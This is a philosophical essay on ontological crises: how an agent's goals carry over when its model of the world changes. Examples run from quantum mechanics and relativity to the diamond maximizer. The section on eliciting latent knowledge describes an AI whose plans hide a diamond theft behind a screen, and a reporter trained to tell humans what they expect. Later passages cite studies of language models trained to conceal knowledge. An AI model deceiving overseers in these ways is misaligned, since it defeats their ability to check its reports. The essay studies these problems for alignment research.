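The agent chooses the high setting whatever u is. The 0.88 probability it gives to quantum mechanics and the unknown theories does not affect the comparison, so the decision rests on a theory it considers 12% likely. If the agent could recognize the right temperature in quantum states, and success there also counted as 1, the low setting would be worth 0.036 + 0.84 × 0.9 = 0.792 and the high one 0.072 + 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.156, each plus the same small amount for the unknown theories. The agent should then choose the low setting.

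This doesn't refute the refinement view, which concerns credences. De Canson notes that some Bayesians, following David Lewis, take the points of the space to be complete possible worlds. On that reading, the quantum worlds were inside "some other theory" all along, and the agent couldn't tell them apart. But even then, a utility function written in terms of classical atoms has no defined value for those worlds.

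For other goals, the list of hypotheses is enough. A physicist who has bet 10 that classical mechanics will fail already knows that "some other theory" is worth 10 to her. She can assign the same value to quantum mechanics without examining its content. The comparison should therefore be at least as detailed as the goal requires.

### An agent that never changes its ontology

Some people in alignment discussions object that a well-specified agent would never replace its states. Suppose its designers write a prior, meaning its starting credences over everything it can represent, and a utility function over the same ontology. The agent can't consider hypotheses outside that prior. When it meets data its designers didn't foresee, it either becomes more and more confused or, if the prior is rich enough, models the data using what it can already represent. In both cases, the utility function still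 applies unchanged.

In the cold tank example, an agent limited to classical particles might conclude that some of them form a hidden machine that calculates the predictions of quantum mechanics and produces matching instrument readings. This belief is strange, but it could predict the readings well. The agent has changed its mind about which classical world it lives in, but its algebra hasn't changed, so by the map test its awareness hasn't either.

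The objection is correct about agents of this kind, and de Blanc can accept it, since he discusses which agents will face a crisis and why anyone might want to build them. But a fixed prior doesn't ensure that the agent still serves its builders' purpose. "Temperature" now refers to the motion of particles in the agent's imagined classical world, including those in the hidden machine, and keeping that quantity steady may have little to do with the tank. The objection includes the concession that a goal humans wrote may no longer match reality as they intended. The agent has a defined utility for every state and no sign that anything is wrong, so the failure may be harder to notice than a crisis.

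AIXI is the extreme case of a fixed prior. Its prior covers every computable environment, so it can't become aware of a new computable theory. Each environment is a program that predicts the agent's inputs, and the programs share no vocabulary for what happens inside them. This doesn't matter for a goal about inputs. But someone who wanted AIXI to look after the tank would have to find the tank separately in each program that contained one.

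So the same change can be a reconceptualization in the builders' model but only a change of belief in the agent's. Whether the ontology changed depends on whose model is meant.

### What to record

Anyone who reports a classification should give enough detail for a reader who made other choices to work out their own verdict:

- **Models:** the old and new lists of states, and whether they belong to the agent, its builders or a later observer.
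- **Catch-all:** whether the old model had one, what it covered, its credence, and any utility attached to it.
- **Map:** which new states fall under which old ones. If another map also fits, the report should give it too, with the reason for preferring the first.
- **Level:** whether the states are theories or arrangements within a theory, and which of these the goal refers to.
- **Inheritance:** which credences and which utilities carried over, listed separately.

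In the shower example, the entry under "map" would record that the old state "Bob, the tenant" continues as "Bob", because the old credences compared individual people. This makes the change an expansion. A reader who takes the old state to mean "any tenant" can see from the entry why they would call it a refinement instead.

For the cold tank, the report would say that quantum mechanics refined a catch-all that had credence 0.1 in the agent's list of theories, and that the credences carried over. It would add that the goal refers to states in classical mechanics and the agent still has no usable utilities for quantum states.

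## Recognizing that the old descriptions no longer apply

Sometimes comparing two models turns up no acceptable map in either direction. This usually indicates a reconceptualization, but a change of categories alone can produce the same result even when every old description still applies.

Suppose a coastal warden sorts animals into fish and mammals and counts whales as fish, until a biologist persuades her to count them as mammals. Her new state "mammal" doesn't determine an old state, because it includes otters, which she already counted as mammals, and whales, which she counted as fish. Her old state "fish" doesn't determine a new state either, because it included herring, which she still counts as fish, and whales, which she now counts as mammals. She can still say everything she used to say, because her old category "fish" is her new one plus whales.

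### The common-refinement test

The test is whether the two models have a common refinement, a third model fine enough to express every proposition of both. Each state of the third model must determine one old state and one new state, and the propositions of both models must keep their truth conditions. When two models sort the same things into different groups, one can build the third by pairing each group in the first with each group in the second.

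| | New: fish | New: mammal |
|---|---|---|
| Old: fish | herring | whales |
| Old: mammal | none | otters |

Three of the four combinations have members, so the warden's change is a refinement followed by a coarsening. The refinement goes from two states to three by separating whales from herring, and the coarsening goes back to two by putting whales with otters. Any regrouping of the same things can be divided into these two steps, however strange the new groups look.

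Suppose her goal is to keep at least 1,000 fish in the bay, which holds 960 herring and 50 whales. She has succeeded in the old sense of "fish", which includes whales and gives a total of 1,010, but failed in the new sense, which counts only the 960 herring. The three-state model can express both goals, so she can keep the old one or knowingly switch to the new one unless she stops distinguishing whales from otters.

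The other kinds of change pass the test easily. After a refinement or a coarsening, the finer of the two models is their common refinement. After an expansion, the new model can express every old proposition once someone has decided what the negations mean in the new states.

Pairing every old state with every new one shouldn't be enough to pass the test, since anyone can do this and call the list of pairs a common refinement. For the child who exchanged a flat Earth for a globe, each pair would specify where everything is on the globe and how high Australia lies on the flat Earth's single vertical scale. But the child now thinks there is no such scale, so the height describes nothing. The extra detail has to concern something the agent still takes to be a matter of fact, like the difference between a whale and an otter. If no amount of such detail would settle an old proposition, the change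 is a reconceptualization.

### Four ways to lose an exact counterpart

The four forms below are a working division of reconceptualizations, and one change can take several forms at once.

| Form | What happens to an old proposition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate reduction | Several new propositions nearly agree with it in familiar conditions and come apart elsewhere | "The beam is level" |
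| Relativization | It is neither true nor false until someone specifies something further | "They are alive now" |
| Elimination | It was about a thing that the new model does without | "The metal has lost its phlogiston" |
| Change in the event algebra | Its parts have counterparts but their combination has none | "The atom is here and has this momentum" |

In an *approximate reduction*, the old proposition has several close substitutes. On a globe, "the beam is level" could mean that every part of the beam is equally far from the Earth's centre, or that the beam is straight and at right angles to a plumb line at its middle. Under the second meaning, the beam's ends are further from the Earth's centre than its middle, by 0.002 millimetres if the beam is 10 metres long and by nearly 200 metres if it is 100 kilometres long.

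A builder who has to make something level to within a millimetre can therefore ignore the ambiguity for any length up to about 225 metres, and the old goal still works within that range. But an agent that pursues a goal hard may leave the range. If its task is to build the longest level platform it can, it will reach lengths where the difference between the two meanings matters, and no fact about the globe makes one of them the real meaning of "level".

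### Relativization: everyone alive now

In Newtonian physics, any two events either happen at the same time or don't. In special relativity, the answer depends on a reference frame, roughly the state of motion of whoever assigns the times. (The hypothesis about the measured speed of light, which Steele and Stefánsson use against Reverse Bayesianism, has no such trouble.) If two observers pass each other at a relative speed v far below the speed of light c, their "now" at a distance d differs by

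Δt = vd/c².

When a sprinter running at 10 metres per second passes someone standing still, "now" in a galaxy 2.5 million light years away differs by about 30 days between their frames. The sprinter's speed is 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ of the speed of light, and that fraction of 2.5 million years is 0.083 years. A child in that galaxy may already have been born in one frame but not in the other. On Earth, the same speed difference shifts "now" by about a billionth of a second at most, so nobody noticed that the old concept was incomplete.

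Bayesian Investor's *Ontological Crises* (2018) turns this into a problem about goals. A programmer who thinks in Newtonian terms builds an AI that cares only about people who exist at present, and dies before he can correct it. Later, people from Earth settle other galaxies. Copies of the AI moving at different velocities may disagree by centuries about when a distant person starts to matter, although they agree on all the facts. For a galaxy 2.5 million light years away, a velocity difference of 12 kilometres per second produces a disagreement of a century. Distant people can also gain and lose moral relevance repeatedly as the Earth rotates. An observer on the equator moves at about 465 metres per second, which shifts "now" in that galaxy by up to 3.9 years in each direction over a day.

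Bayesian Investor lists six ways the AI might resolve this. It could use its own reference frame, which stays closest to what the programmer wrote, or adopt one standard frame for all copies. A natural standard is the frame in which the cosmic background radiation looks about equally bright in all directions. The Sun moves at about 370 kilometres per second relative to that frame, so choosing it could shift the cut-off by up to about 3,000 years.

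Two other options use light cones, on which all observers at the same place and moment agree. The AI could count only people born in its past light cone, meaning that light from their birth has had time to reach it. Then nobody born in the distant galaxy during the last 2.5 million years would count. Or it could count everyone born outside its future light cone, which would include people born in that galaxy up to 2.5 million years from now. The remaining options drop the restriction to present people. The AI could decide that date of birth never matters morally, or guess what the programmer would have chosen if he had abandoned his view.

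Each reference frame defines "now" exactly, so picking one makes the old goal well defined again. But relativity gives no reason to prefer one frame over another, and the Newtonian programmer had no view on which to use. The light-cone options are much further from what he wrote, and I expect few people who care only about the present would accept either.

### Elimination: phlogiston

Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials release a substance called phlogiston, and that metals release it when they rust. On the modern view, both combine with oxygen instead. A chemist who accepts the modern view can still entertain the phlogiston theory and give it a credence near 0, so she has not lost any of the theories she could consider before. But she runs into trouble when she tries to describe the world she now believes in using the old terms.

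Suppose an agent's goal is to minimize the phlogiston released in a town. Phlogiston does not exist, so if the agent translates this goal strictly, the amount released is 0 whatever happens. The translation is exact but useless, because it leaves the agent indifferent between a town on fire and a town that is not.

The agent could instead look for something that fills phlogiston's role. "Phlogiston released" might become "oxygen taken up", which ranks fires sensibly and also covers rust, as the old theory did. But phlogiston was supposed to be in the fuel, and the oxygen comes from the air. If the goal had been to collect phlogiston in a jar, collecting oxygen would not achieve it. Some chemists of the time identified phlogiston with hydrogen, which can be collected in a jar. But pure charcoal, which they considered rich in phlogiston, contains no hydrogen. No single modern substance does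 everything phlogiston was supposed to do, so the agent has to know which of phlogiston's roles mattered to the goal.

One substitute covers most of the old uses of "phlogiston." "Soul" is harder to replace, because for many people the soul both kept the body alive and did the thinking. A patient may have a beating heart but no brain activity. Someone who wants to protect souls, but no longer believes that one thing does both jobs, has to decide whether this patient still has what she set out to protect.

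Formal work on awareness is of little help with elimination. The nearest case is Steele and Stefánsson's example of a former believer in homeopathy, whose aim of getting well can be described without mentioning homeopathy.

### Position and momentum in quantum mechanics

In the first three forms, every proposition about the new model still follows the ordinary rules for "and", "or" and "not". The shift from classical to quantum mechanics changes those rules.

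Classical mechanics describes a particle by its position q and momentum p (mass times velocity). A state is a pair (q, p), and a proposition is a set of such pairs. "The position is in the range X" is one set, "the momentum is in the range Y" is another, and their overlap is the proposition that both are true.

A quantum state is a vector ψ of length 1 in a Hilbert space, a space with lengths and angles that may have infinitely many dimensions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Logic and Probability Theory* explains, the proposition that a quantity has a value in some range corresponds to a projection, an operator that drops a vector at right angles onto a subspace (a line, a plane or some larger flat part of the space). The squared length of the projected ψ is the probability that a measurement finds the value in that range. The old propositions "the position is in X"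 and "the momentum is in Y" therefore both have counterparts, the projections A and B.

Their conjunction does not. Two projections belong to a common Boolean algebra, in which "and", "or" and "not" follow the usual rules, exactly when they commute, which means that AB = BA. If they do, AB is itself a projection and stands for "both". For position and momentum ranges of limited size they don't commute. (They do for certain repeating patterns of ranges, but "in this box" is not a pattern of that kind.)

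If we instead translated "and" as the overlap of the two subspaces, "the cup is on the table and moving slower than a metre per second" would be a contradiction. According to a theorem in *Heisenberg's Uncertainty Principle* (Busch, Heinonen and Lahti, 2007), if a particle is certain to be in a bounded range X, the probability that its momentum is in a bounded range Y is neither 0 nor 1. So no state makes both certain, and the subspaces share only the zero vector, which stands for the proposition that is always false.

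### Spin and the distributive law

The same failure is easier to see with spin, which needs only two dimensions. For an electron, a measurement of spin along any direction has two possible results. Call them up and down for the vertical direction, and right and left for a horizontal one. One can represent these as

up = (1, 0), down = (0, 1), right = (1, 1)/√2, left = (1, −1)/√2.

Each result corresponds to the line through its vector. "Or" stands for everything that two lines span together, and "and" for what they share. In a Boolean algebra, "A and (B or C)" is always the same proposition as "(A and B) or (A and C)". This is the distributive law, and Calude, Hertling and Svozil (2014), in *Embedding Quantum Universes into Classical Ones*, use spin to show that it fails:

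up and (left or right) = up and (always true) = up,

(up and left) or (up and right) = false or false = false.

The lines for left and right span the whole plane, so "left or right" is always true. "Up and left" is false because the lines for up and left meet only at the origin.

A common refinement that kept all these operations would have four states, one for each combination of a vertical and a horizontal answer. "Up" would be the union of "up and left" and "up and right", and the two lines of the calculation would agree. Since the lines disagree, no such refinement exists.

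Reading "and" as "and then" does not recover the classical proposition "up and right" either, because that proposition had a single probability, while the probability of two yeses depends on the order of measurement. Suppose an electron's spin is up. If an experimenter asks first whether it is up and then whether it is right, the probability of two yeses is 1 × 1/2 = 1/2. If she asks in the opposite order, it is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

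Philosophers disagree about what this means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hilary Putnam's view that the distributive law is not true of the physical world and that logic needs revision. On the rival, operational view, projections only describe measurement results, and we shouldn't expect results that nobody can obtain together to combine like ordinary propositions. A person comparing two models can leave this dispute open, because on both views the old joint proposition has no counterpart in the new model.

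Either way, the standard models of awareness don't cover the change. Steele and Stefánsson require an agent's propositions to form a Boolean algebra at every stage, so their model can't represent an agent that reasons with projections. Some quantum decision theories, however, start from projections.

### What the Kochen–Specker theorem adds

The operational view suggests an easier test: perhaps a common refinement needs to preserve "and", "or" and "not" only among propositions that one measurement can settle together. A classical model can pass this test for spin in two dimensions. Each result belongs to only one measurement, so a state can assign an answer to every direction without conflict.

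Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published a theorem in 1967 showing that, in three or more dimensions, quantum propositions cannot be embedded in a classical algebra, so the agent cannot keep a classical state space and merely make it richer. This embedding is the reverse of looking for classical propositions inside the quantum model.

In three dimensions, a full measurement corresponds to three directions at right angles to one another, and exactly one of them gets a "yes". A classical state would fix the result of every measurement. It would therefore mark every direction with 1 or 0, with exactly one 1 in each such triple. Calude and colleagues give a geometric proof that no such marking exists:

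1. Some direction has the mark 1. Turn the sphere of directions so that this one is the north pole. Every point on the equator is at right angles to it and so has the mark 0.
2. Suppose a point q between the equator and the pole has the mark 0. Draw the great circle on which q is the northernmost point. It crosses the equator at right angles to q, at a point that also has the mark 0. The direction at right angles to both must then have the mark 1. It is at right angles to the whole circle, so every point on the circle has the mark 0.
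3. The same step works from any point of that circle, and repeated steps reach every point of the northern hemisphere that is further south than q. A 0 at one latitude therefore forces a 0 at all lower ones.
4. Take a triple with one point on the equator and two at latitude 45°. The point on the equator has a 0, so one of the others has a 0 and the other a 1. Everything below 45° must then be 0. Everything above must be 1, because a 0 there would force a 0 on both points at 45°.
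5. The 1s therefore fill a cap around the north pole that ends at 45°. But any other direction in the cap also has the mark 1, and by the same argument the 1s must fill an equal cap around that direction. The two caps don't coincide, which is a contradiction.

So even the weaker kind of common refinement doesn't exist. Embeddings into a classical algebra are still possible if one gives up some of the logical operations. Calude and colleagues describe some that preserve "not" but lose "and" and "or", and others that do the reverse. Svozil (2021), in *Varieties of contextuality based on probability and structural nonembeddability*, distinguishes the structural failure from a milder kind, in which a classical model is available but the probabilities are not classical.

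The theorem also relies on exact directions. In *Notes to Quantum Logic and Probability Theory*, Wilce (2012) cites David Meyer, Rob Clifton and Adrian Kent, who found a set of measurements that comes arbitrarily close to every quantum measurement and allows a classical marking. Experiments of limited precision may therefore be unable to rule out such models, though Wilce says nobody has seriously entertained a detailed theory of this kind.

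### How Bohmian mechanics escapes

The proof assumes that a direction has the same mark in every triple it belongs to. Without this assumption, a classical model is always possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how to build one by treating the same result in two different measurements as two separate results. A state then assigns one result to each measurement, and the results for different measurements never have to agree. The entry calls such models ad hoc and badly non-local.

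Bohmian mechanics, which David Bohm published in 1952, uses the same loophole in a less arbitrary way. Every particle always has a definite position, and the wave function ψ determines its velocity. A state consists of ψ and all the positions. The result of a spin measurement depends on the state and on how the experimenter arranges the apparatus, so a direction doesn't have one fixed mark. The theory is still non-local, since a particle's velocity can depend instantaneously on the positions of distant particles.

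A Bohmian state fixes each particle's position and velocity, so it corresponds to exactly one classical state. The statement "The atom is here and moves at this speed" therefore has an exact counterpart again. By the map test, an agent that moves from classical to Bohmian mechanics has refined its model and greatly changed its beliefs about how particles move.

However, that counterpart may not be the right one for the old goal. In Bohmian mechanics, an atom in the lowest energy state of a closed box is at rest, but an experimenter who removes the walls and times its flight will find it moving. Classical mechanics used one number for both the atom's present momentum and the result of such a measurement, but in Bohmian mechanics the two differ. A goal about momentum therefore still has two candidate translations.

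Bohmian mechanics makes the same experimental predictions as standard quantum mechanics, so no experiment can show which kind of change the agent has undergone. The kind of change depends on which interpretation the agent's new model uses, so a report of the classification should name that interpretation.

### Recovering the temperature goal

De Blanc leaves open how his agent's temperature goal should carry over to a quantum ontology. Ordinary physics supplies most of an answer.

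In a classical gas, temperature measures the average kinetic energy of the atoms:

(3/2)kT = average of p²/2m,

where m is an atom's mass and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. In quantum mechanics, kinetic energy is an operator K, and its expected value in the state ψ is the inner product ⟨Kψ, ψ⟩. The agent can therefore replace the classical average with a quantum one:

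T(ψ) = (2/3k) × average of ⟨Kψ, ψ⟩ over the atoms.

This works because the goal never required an exact position and an exact momentum together. Propositions about total kinetic energy all commute, so they form an ordinary Boolean algebra. The two theories as a whole have no common refinement, but an agent only needs one for the propositions its goal involves.

The words "within a given region" do reintroduce position, though only roughly. Busch and Lahti (1995), in *The Complementarity of Quantum Observables*, call two observables coexistent if a third contains the statistics of both, and so is in effect a common refinement for measurement results. Exact position and momentum are not coexistent, but suitably blurred versions of them are.

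The blur is tiny for a gas. Busch and colleagues cite a calculation that position and momentum can each lie in a chosen range with 99% probability when the product of the two ranges is 6.25 × 2πħ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a nitrogen molecule in a range one micrometre wide, the range of speeds can be as narrow as about 0.09 metres per second, while such molecules move at around 500 metres per second at room temperature. An agent can therefore say which molecules are in the room and how fast they move far more precisely than a thermostat needs. The agent also has to identify atoms in a model that may not treat them as basic objects, and this is an approximate reduction like that of "level".

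An expected value can mislead. A tank with an even chance of being at 100 K or 500 K has an expected temperature of 300 K, but it is certain not to be at 300 K. The agent should assign a utility to each possible result and average those utilities, rather than average the temperatures first. It can do so here because the total kinetic energy is a single observable with a well-defined probability for each result.

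The translation also breaks down in the cold, where atoms keep some kinetic energy however much heat one removes. Suppose the region contains a solid whose atoms all vibrate at one frequency ω, with ħω/k = 100 K. If the agent reads the temperature from the kinetic energy, it gets

(50 K) × coth(50 K / T),

where T is what a good thermometer shows and coth is the hyperbolic cotangent.

| Thermometer | Temperature read from kinetic energy |
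|---|---|
| 300 K | 302.8 K |
| 100 K | 108.2 K |
| 50 K | 65.7 K |
| 10 K | 50.0 K |

At room temperature the error is about 1%. But an agent that has to keep this solid at 10 K would read 50 K when the solid reached 10 K, and would keep cooling it to no effect. It would do better to define temperature by the direction heat flows, which is close to what a thermometer registers. The two definitions agree in classical physics, so the programmers had no reason to say which they meant. The agent can use either for a warm room, but for a very cold tank it needs to know that the programmers probably cared about what a thermometer would register.

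### Classical goals with no good translation

Other goals use the combinations that quantum mechanics lacks. Suppose an agent has to hold a hydrogen atom within a one-nanometre range along a line and keep its speed along that line below one metre per second. A classical atom could satisfy both conditions with certainty, so the two probabilities could add up to 2. For a quantum atom, Busch and colleagues give an upper limit on this sum, which is about 1.07 with these numbers, so an atom that is certain to be in place has at most a 7% chance of being slow enough. The agent has to trade one condition against the other, but the classical goal doesn't specify how much of one to give up for the other.

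A goal can also depend on facts about the past that the new model doesn't include. An interferometer splits a beam of light into two paths and then recombines them. A programmer who thinks of photons as small balls might reward an agent for each photon that takes the upper path. But when the paths produce a full interference pattern, standard quantum mechanics includes no fact about which path a photon took. Busch and Lahti show that an experimenter can get uncertain information about the path while still seeing an interference pattern with reduced contrast. This would let the agent estimate a reward, but only by changing the experiment.

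Some goals fail because the new model has fewer states than the old one. In classical mechanics, one can label two identical atoms and distinguish "atom 1 on the left, atom 2 on the right" from the reverse. In quantum mechanics, exchanging two identical atoms gives the same physical state, so this part of the change is a coarsening. If the old utility function gave 10 to one arrangement and 0 to the other, the agent now has two old values for a single new state, and no further fact about the atoms would determine which to use.

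## Sorting the standard examples from AI alignment

Most of the standard examples in alignment involve a milder change than the shift from classical to quantum mechanics. Bayesian Investor remarks that writers usually choose ontological crises where it seems fairly obvious how people would want to resolve them. The four-step comparison explains why the resolutions seem obvious. In many of these examples, each new state determines exactly one old state, so the old goal can be translated exactly. In some others, the agent's awareness hasn't changed.

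### The diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer is a hypothetical agent with unlimited computing power whose only goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, explains that this goal lets theorists set aside the difficulty of describing complicated human values. The amount of diamond seems easy to define as the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms.

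Suppose the agent's programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. Each state in the agent's model is a list of every atom with its element and bonds, and carbon is a basic type. Then the agent discovers that atoms have parts. Common sense suggests that a carbon atom was a nucleus with six protons all along, and that the agent should now count such nuclei. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says that nobody has a candidate formula for it.

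The map from new states to old ones is easy to find. A new state gives the number of protons and neutrons in every nucleus, and the number of protons determines the element, so each new state fixes one old state. Every old arrangement of atoms also has successors among the new states. Chemists always applied "carbon" to samples in which about one atom in a hundred is carbon-13, which has seven neutrons where carbon-12 has six. "Six protons" therefore matches the truth conditions of "carbon" as chemists used it, so the change is a refinement.

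An agent's model counts 100 carbon atoms deep inside a crystal, each bonded to four carbon neighbours, as 100 atoms of diamond. The agent then learns that 99 of them are carbon-12 and one is carbon-13. The new count depends on whether its definition of carbon includes carbon-13.

| Definition of "carbon" in the new model | Atoms that count as diamond |
|---|---|
| Six protons | 100 |
| Six protons and six neutrons | 95 |
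| A mass of 12.01 atomic units | 0 |

The second definition excludes the carbon-13 atom and also its four neighbours, which under that definition are bonded to only three carbon atoms each. A chemist who thought all carbon atoms were alike might have written the third. The average atomic mass in this sample is 12.01, but carbon-12 has a mass of 12 and carbon-13 of 13.003, so no atom fits the definition. A goal that relied on it would turn out to be about something that doesn't exist, like the goal about phlogiston.

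If carbon is defined exactly as having six protons, the old state "these 100 atoms are carbon" splits into 2¹⁰⁰ finer states, since each atom can be either isotope, and all of them inherit the old utility. Whether they should is a separate question, which Arbital compares to asking how much to care about chimpanzees once we understand that minds are made of parts, some of which chimpanzees share with us. The entry suggests separating the formal task, which would remain even if carbon had only one isotope, from deciding such edge cases. The map does the formal task, but whoever set the goal has to decide the edge cases.

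Learning nuclear physics also changes the agent's beliefs. Carbon-14 decays into nitrogen and stars make carbon from helium, whereas in the old model atoms never changed element. The agent learns that it can make far more diamond than it thought possible, but "carbon" means what it did before. The interior of a neutron star, which contains matter but no atoms, corresponds to no state in the old model, so adding it is an expansion. The existing definition of diamond is enough to assign it a value, because a region without carbon atoms contains no diamond.

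The refinement fails for the concept of a bond. In the old model, two atoms either have a bond or don't. In quantum mechanics, a covalent bond is a pattern in the electrons that two atoms share, and it weakens gradually as the atoms move apart, so counting bonds requires a threshold. Any sensible threshold gives the same count for a diamond in a ring, but not for carbon that is halfway to becoming vapour. The old concept therefore reduces to the new model only approximately, and an agent with a lax threshold might fill the universe with material that people wouldn't accept as diamond.

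### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital distinguishes two difficulties that can be confused in the diamond example. *Unknown substrate* means the designers don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of, like the programmers who had never heard of nuclei. *Unknown representation* means the designers know what diamonds are but can't find them in the agent's model of the world.

To illustrate the second, Arbital describes a model that stores each carbon atom as a token of type 6, with a list of the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function counts the type-6 tokens whose lists contain exactly four others of type 6. Suppose the agent then finds a more efficient format that stores each perfect crystal as a single record of its material, size, position and orientation. The agent can still work out where every atom is, but the record contains no type-6 tokens, so the utility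 function returns zero.

Since each format determines the other, the map between them is one-to-one and onto. The agent has only renamed its states, so its awareness hasn't changed. The goal failed because the designers had tied it to a file format. Unknown representation is a mismatch between designer and agent at a single time, so we should compare the designer's list with the agent's, not the agent's earlier list with its later one. According to Arbital, designers will probably meet this problem long before their agent discovers new physics.

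The entry suggests several remedies. Designers could restrict the agent to hypotheses in a language they can read, then search its model for things bonded to four similar things. They could define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Or the agent could ask its programmers when it is unsure, though it would first have to find them. If its preferences describe programmers as made of carbon atoms and its model contains only quantum fields, it will have the same trouble identifying programmers as it had identifying diamonds.

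A commenter on the entry objects that the whole difficulty comes from the toy example, because nobody would seriously hand-write a definition of value in terms of an agent's ontology. An agent that learned from experience what "programmer" refers to could reuse that method under a new physical theory. This is a good answer to unknown substrate. But an agent that learns a word from examples still has to choose among the meanings that fit them, and the next example shows how it could choose badly.

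### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), poses the problem for machine learning. In its example, an AI system operates the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. The system's predictor uses the first part of a camera's video and a proposed plan to predict the rest of the video. Humans judge how good the predicted videos look, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best.

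Some plans might let a thief take the diamond while a screen in front of the camera shows it still in place. To predict that video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, but the humans see only the video. Christiano and colleagues therefore want to train a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting the reporter to answer honestly.

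"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" assumes that the human and the predictor each reason with a Bayesian network. The human's network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor may instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. The values of these variables determine the value of the human's variable, so the predictor's model of the diamond's location refines the human's. The desired reporter is the *direct translator*, which converts the predictor's values into the human's. The feared alternative is the *human simulator*, which works out what a human would conclude from the video.

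| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a screen | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters are maps from the predictor's states to the human's answers. If the training data contains only cases like the first two, both score perfectly. But if it also includes five cases of the third kind in which humans wrongly answered "yes", the direct translator is marked wrong on all five and the human simulator on none, so training favours the human simulator, which is the wrong map.

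Christiano and colleagues consider penalizing complicated reporters, since the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while a translation may get longer as the predictor grows, so the human simulator could be the simpler of the two when the predictor is large enough.

Refinement is the easy case. Christiano and colleagues also consider a predictor that forecasts society from principles about memes without representing individual people, which would be a coarsening if those people can't be recovered from its variables. They worry most about messy models that a human wouldn't recognize as using abstractions at all. The best predictor may lack the familiar variables for diamonds and robbers. Whether this is a reconceptualization has to stay open, because nobody can list the states of such a model, and failing to find a map doesn't show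 that none exists.

One of their border cases is easier to classify. Humans believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI's model contains viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party because of a virus, Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to answer that miasma was present. If someone poisoned the guests instead, it should answer that there was none. This is an elimination, in which the virus replaces miasma as the explanation for why people fall ill together. Christiano and colleagues add that no such case could count as a clear failure of an ELK method, because the human idea of miasma isn't detailed enough for the answers to be unambiguous.

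### ELK in 2025 and 2026

Christiano and colleagues hoped in 2021 to make significant progress within a year. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* applies a follow-up idea to the same vault: distinguish cases where the diamond really stays from cases where it only appears to. Researchers would find out why the predictor normally predicts that the diamond will be visible, then flag any such prediction produced in a different way. This would avoid translating the predictor's whole ontology.

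In 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) turned to the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average behaviour from its structure more accurately than by running it on random inputs (*Competing with sampling*, 2025). The explanations of that structure may be as large as the network and as hard for a human to read. They are meant as input to an algorithm, so they wouldn't by themselves tell anyone which part of a model represents the diamond.

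By 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had mostly set aside anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer writes that nobody has managed to turn the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. Christiano has since returned as executive director. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives the organization about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete.

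Other researchers have experimented on language models that may withhold what they know. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to act on a fact, such as the user being female, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to extract the secret was to write the start of the model's reply and let it continue. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) uses a model's internal states to identify which of several answers it recognizes as correct. Balanced accuracy across eight models was 0.70 to 0.87, where chance is 0.25.

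The evidence for hidden knowledge needs careful controls. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models write out their answers, a baseline using ten features of the visible text matches or beats probes of the models' internal states. The paper also describes a task that avoids this problem, in which an ant walks on a grid and a proposed final position doesn't by itself reveal whether it is correct. On short walks, a probe scored 0.70, while guessing from the position alone scored 0.50. On walks too long for the model to track, the probe scored 0.58.

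All these experiments concern facts that people can state, such as a user's sex or an ant's position. They test whether a probe can find a proposition that both the model and people can represent, which is the mildest form of unknown representation. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports reasonable generalization from limited supervision, but describes the main challenge for ELK as generalizing to questions that humans can't check. None of this work yet tests a model whose concepts differ from ours.

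### Lost faith, spare change and copies of oneself

The loss of faith that LessWrong's encyclopedia gives as its human example is a change of belief. Wei Dai reaches a similar verdict in *Ontological Crisis in Humans*, a LessWrong post from December 2012. Dai argues that a world of gods, oneself, other people and "dumb matter" isn't very different from one without gods, since the second is just the first with the number of gods set to zero.

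The old goal can even continue to guide action. Suppose a former believer values pleasing God at 1,000 and a free Sunday morning at 1, and now gives God's existence a credence of 0.01. Going to church is still worth 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 to her, so she should go until her credence falls below 0.001. If she instead becomes certain that there is no God, and her only goal was to avoid whatever displeases him, then every act satisfies that goal equally. One participant in the discussion suggests that she could do what God would want if he existed, but this replaces the old goal with a new one, as oxygen replaced phlogiston.

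Dai's own example is a robot that collects spare change around a house. Its utility function refers to the everyday objects in its model. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics, and the robot crashes because its utility function no longer receives the kind of input it was defined on. Yet the arrangement of particles in a house determines where the coins are, except in rare cases such as a half-melted coin, so the change is very nearly a refinement. The robot crashes because the prankster didn't supply the map from particle arrangements to everyday objects.

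Arbital interprets some human distress in a similar way. People who hear that reality is only "atoms and the void" may feel that it has no room for love, because their desires respond to their everyday representation of a person, such as a friend, and not to a description of atoms. The new description still includes the friend, but one has to know how to recognize a person in it.

Dai is more interested in pain and selfishness. In everyday thinking, we treat an amount of pain as a label on a person, and one person has the special label "self". Whether moving to physics is a refinement depends on whether the physical facts settle how much pain somebody feels, which philosophers of mind dispute. If they do, the move is a refinement, even though nobody can write down the map from physical facts to pain. If they don't, no amount of physical detail will supply an exact counterpart to an amount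 of pain.

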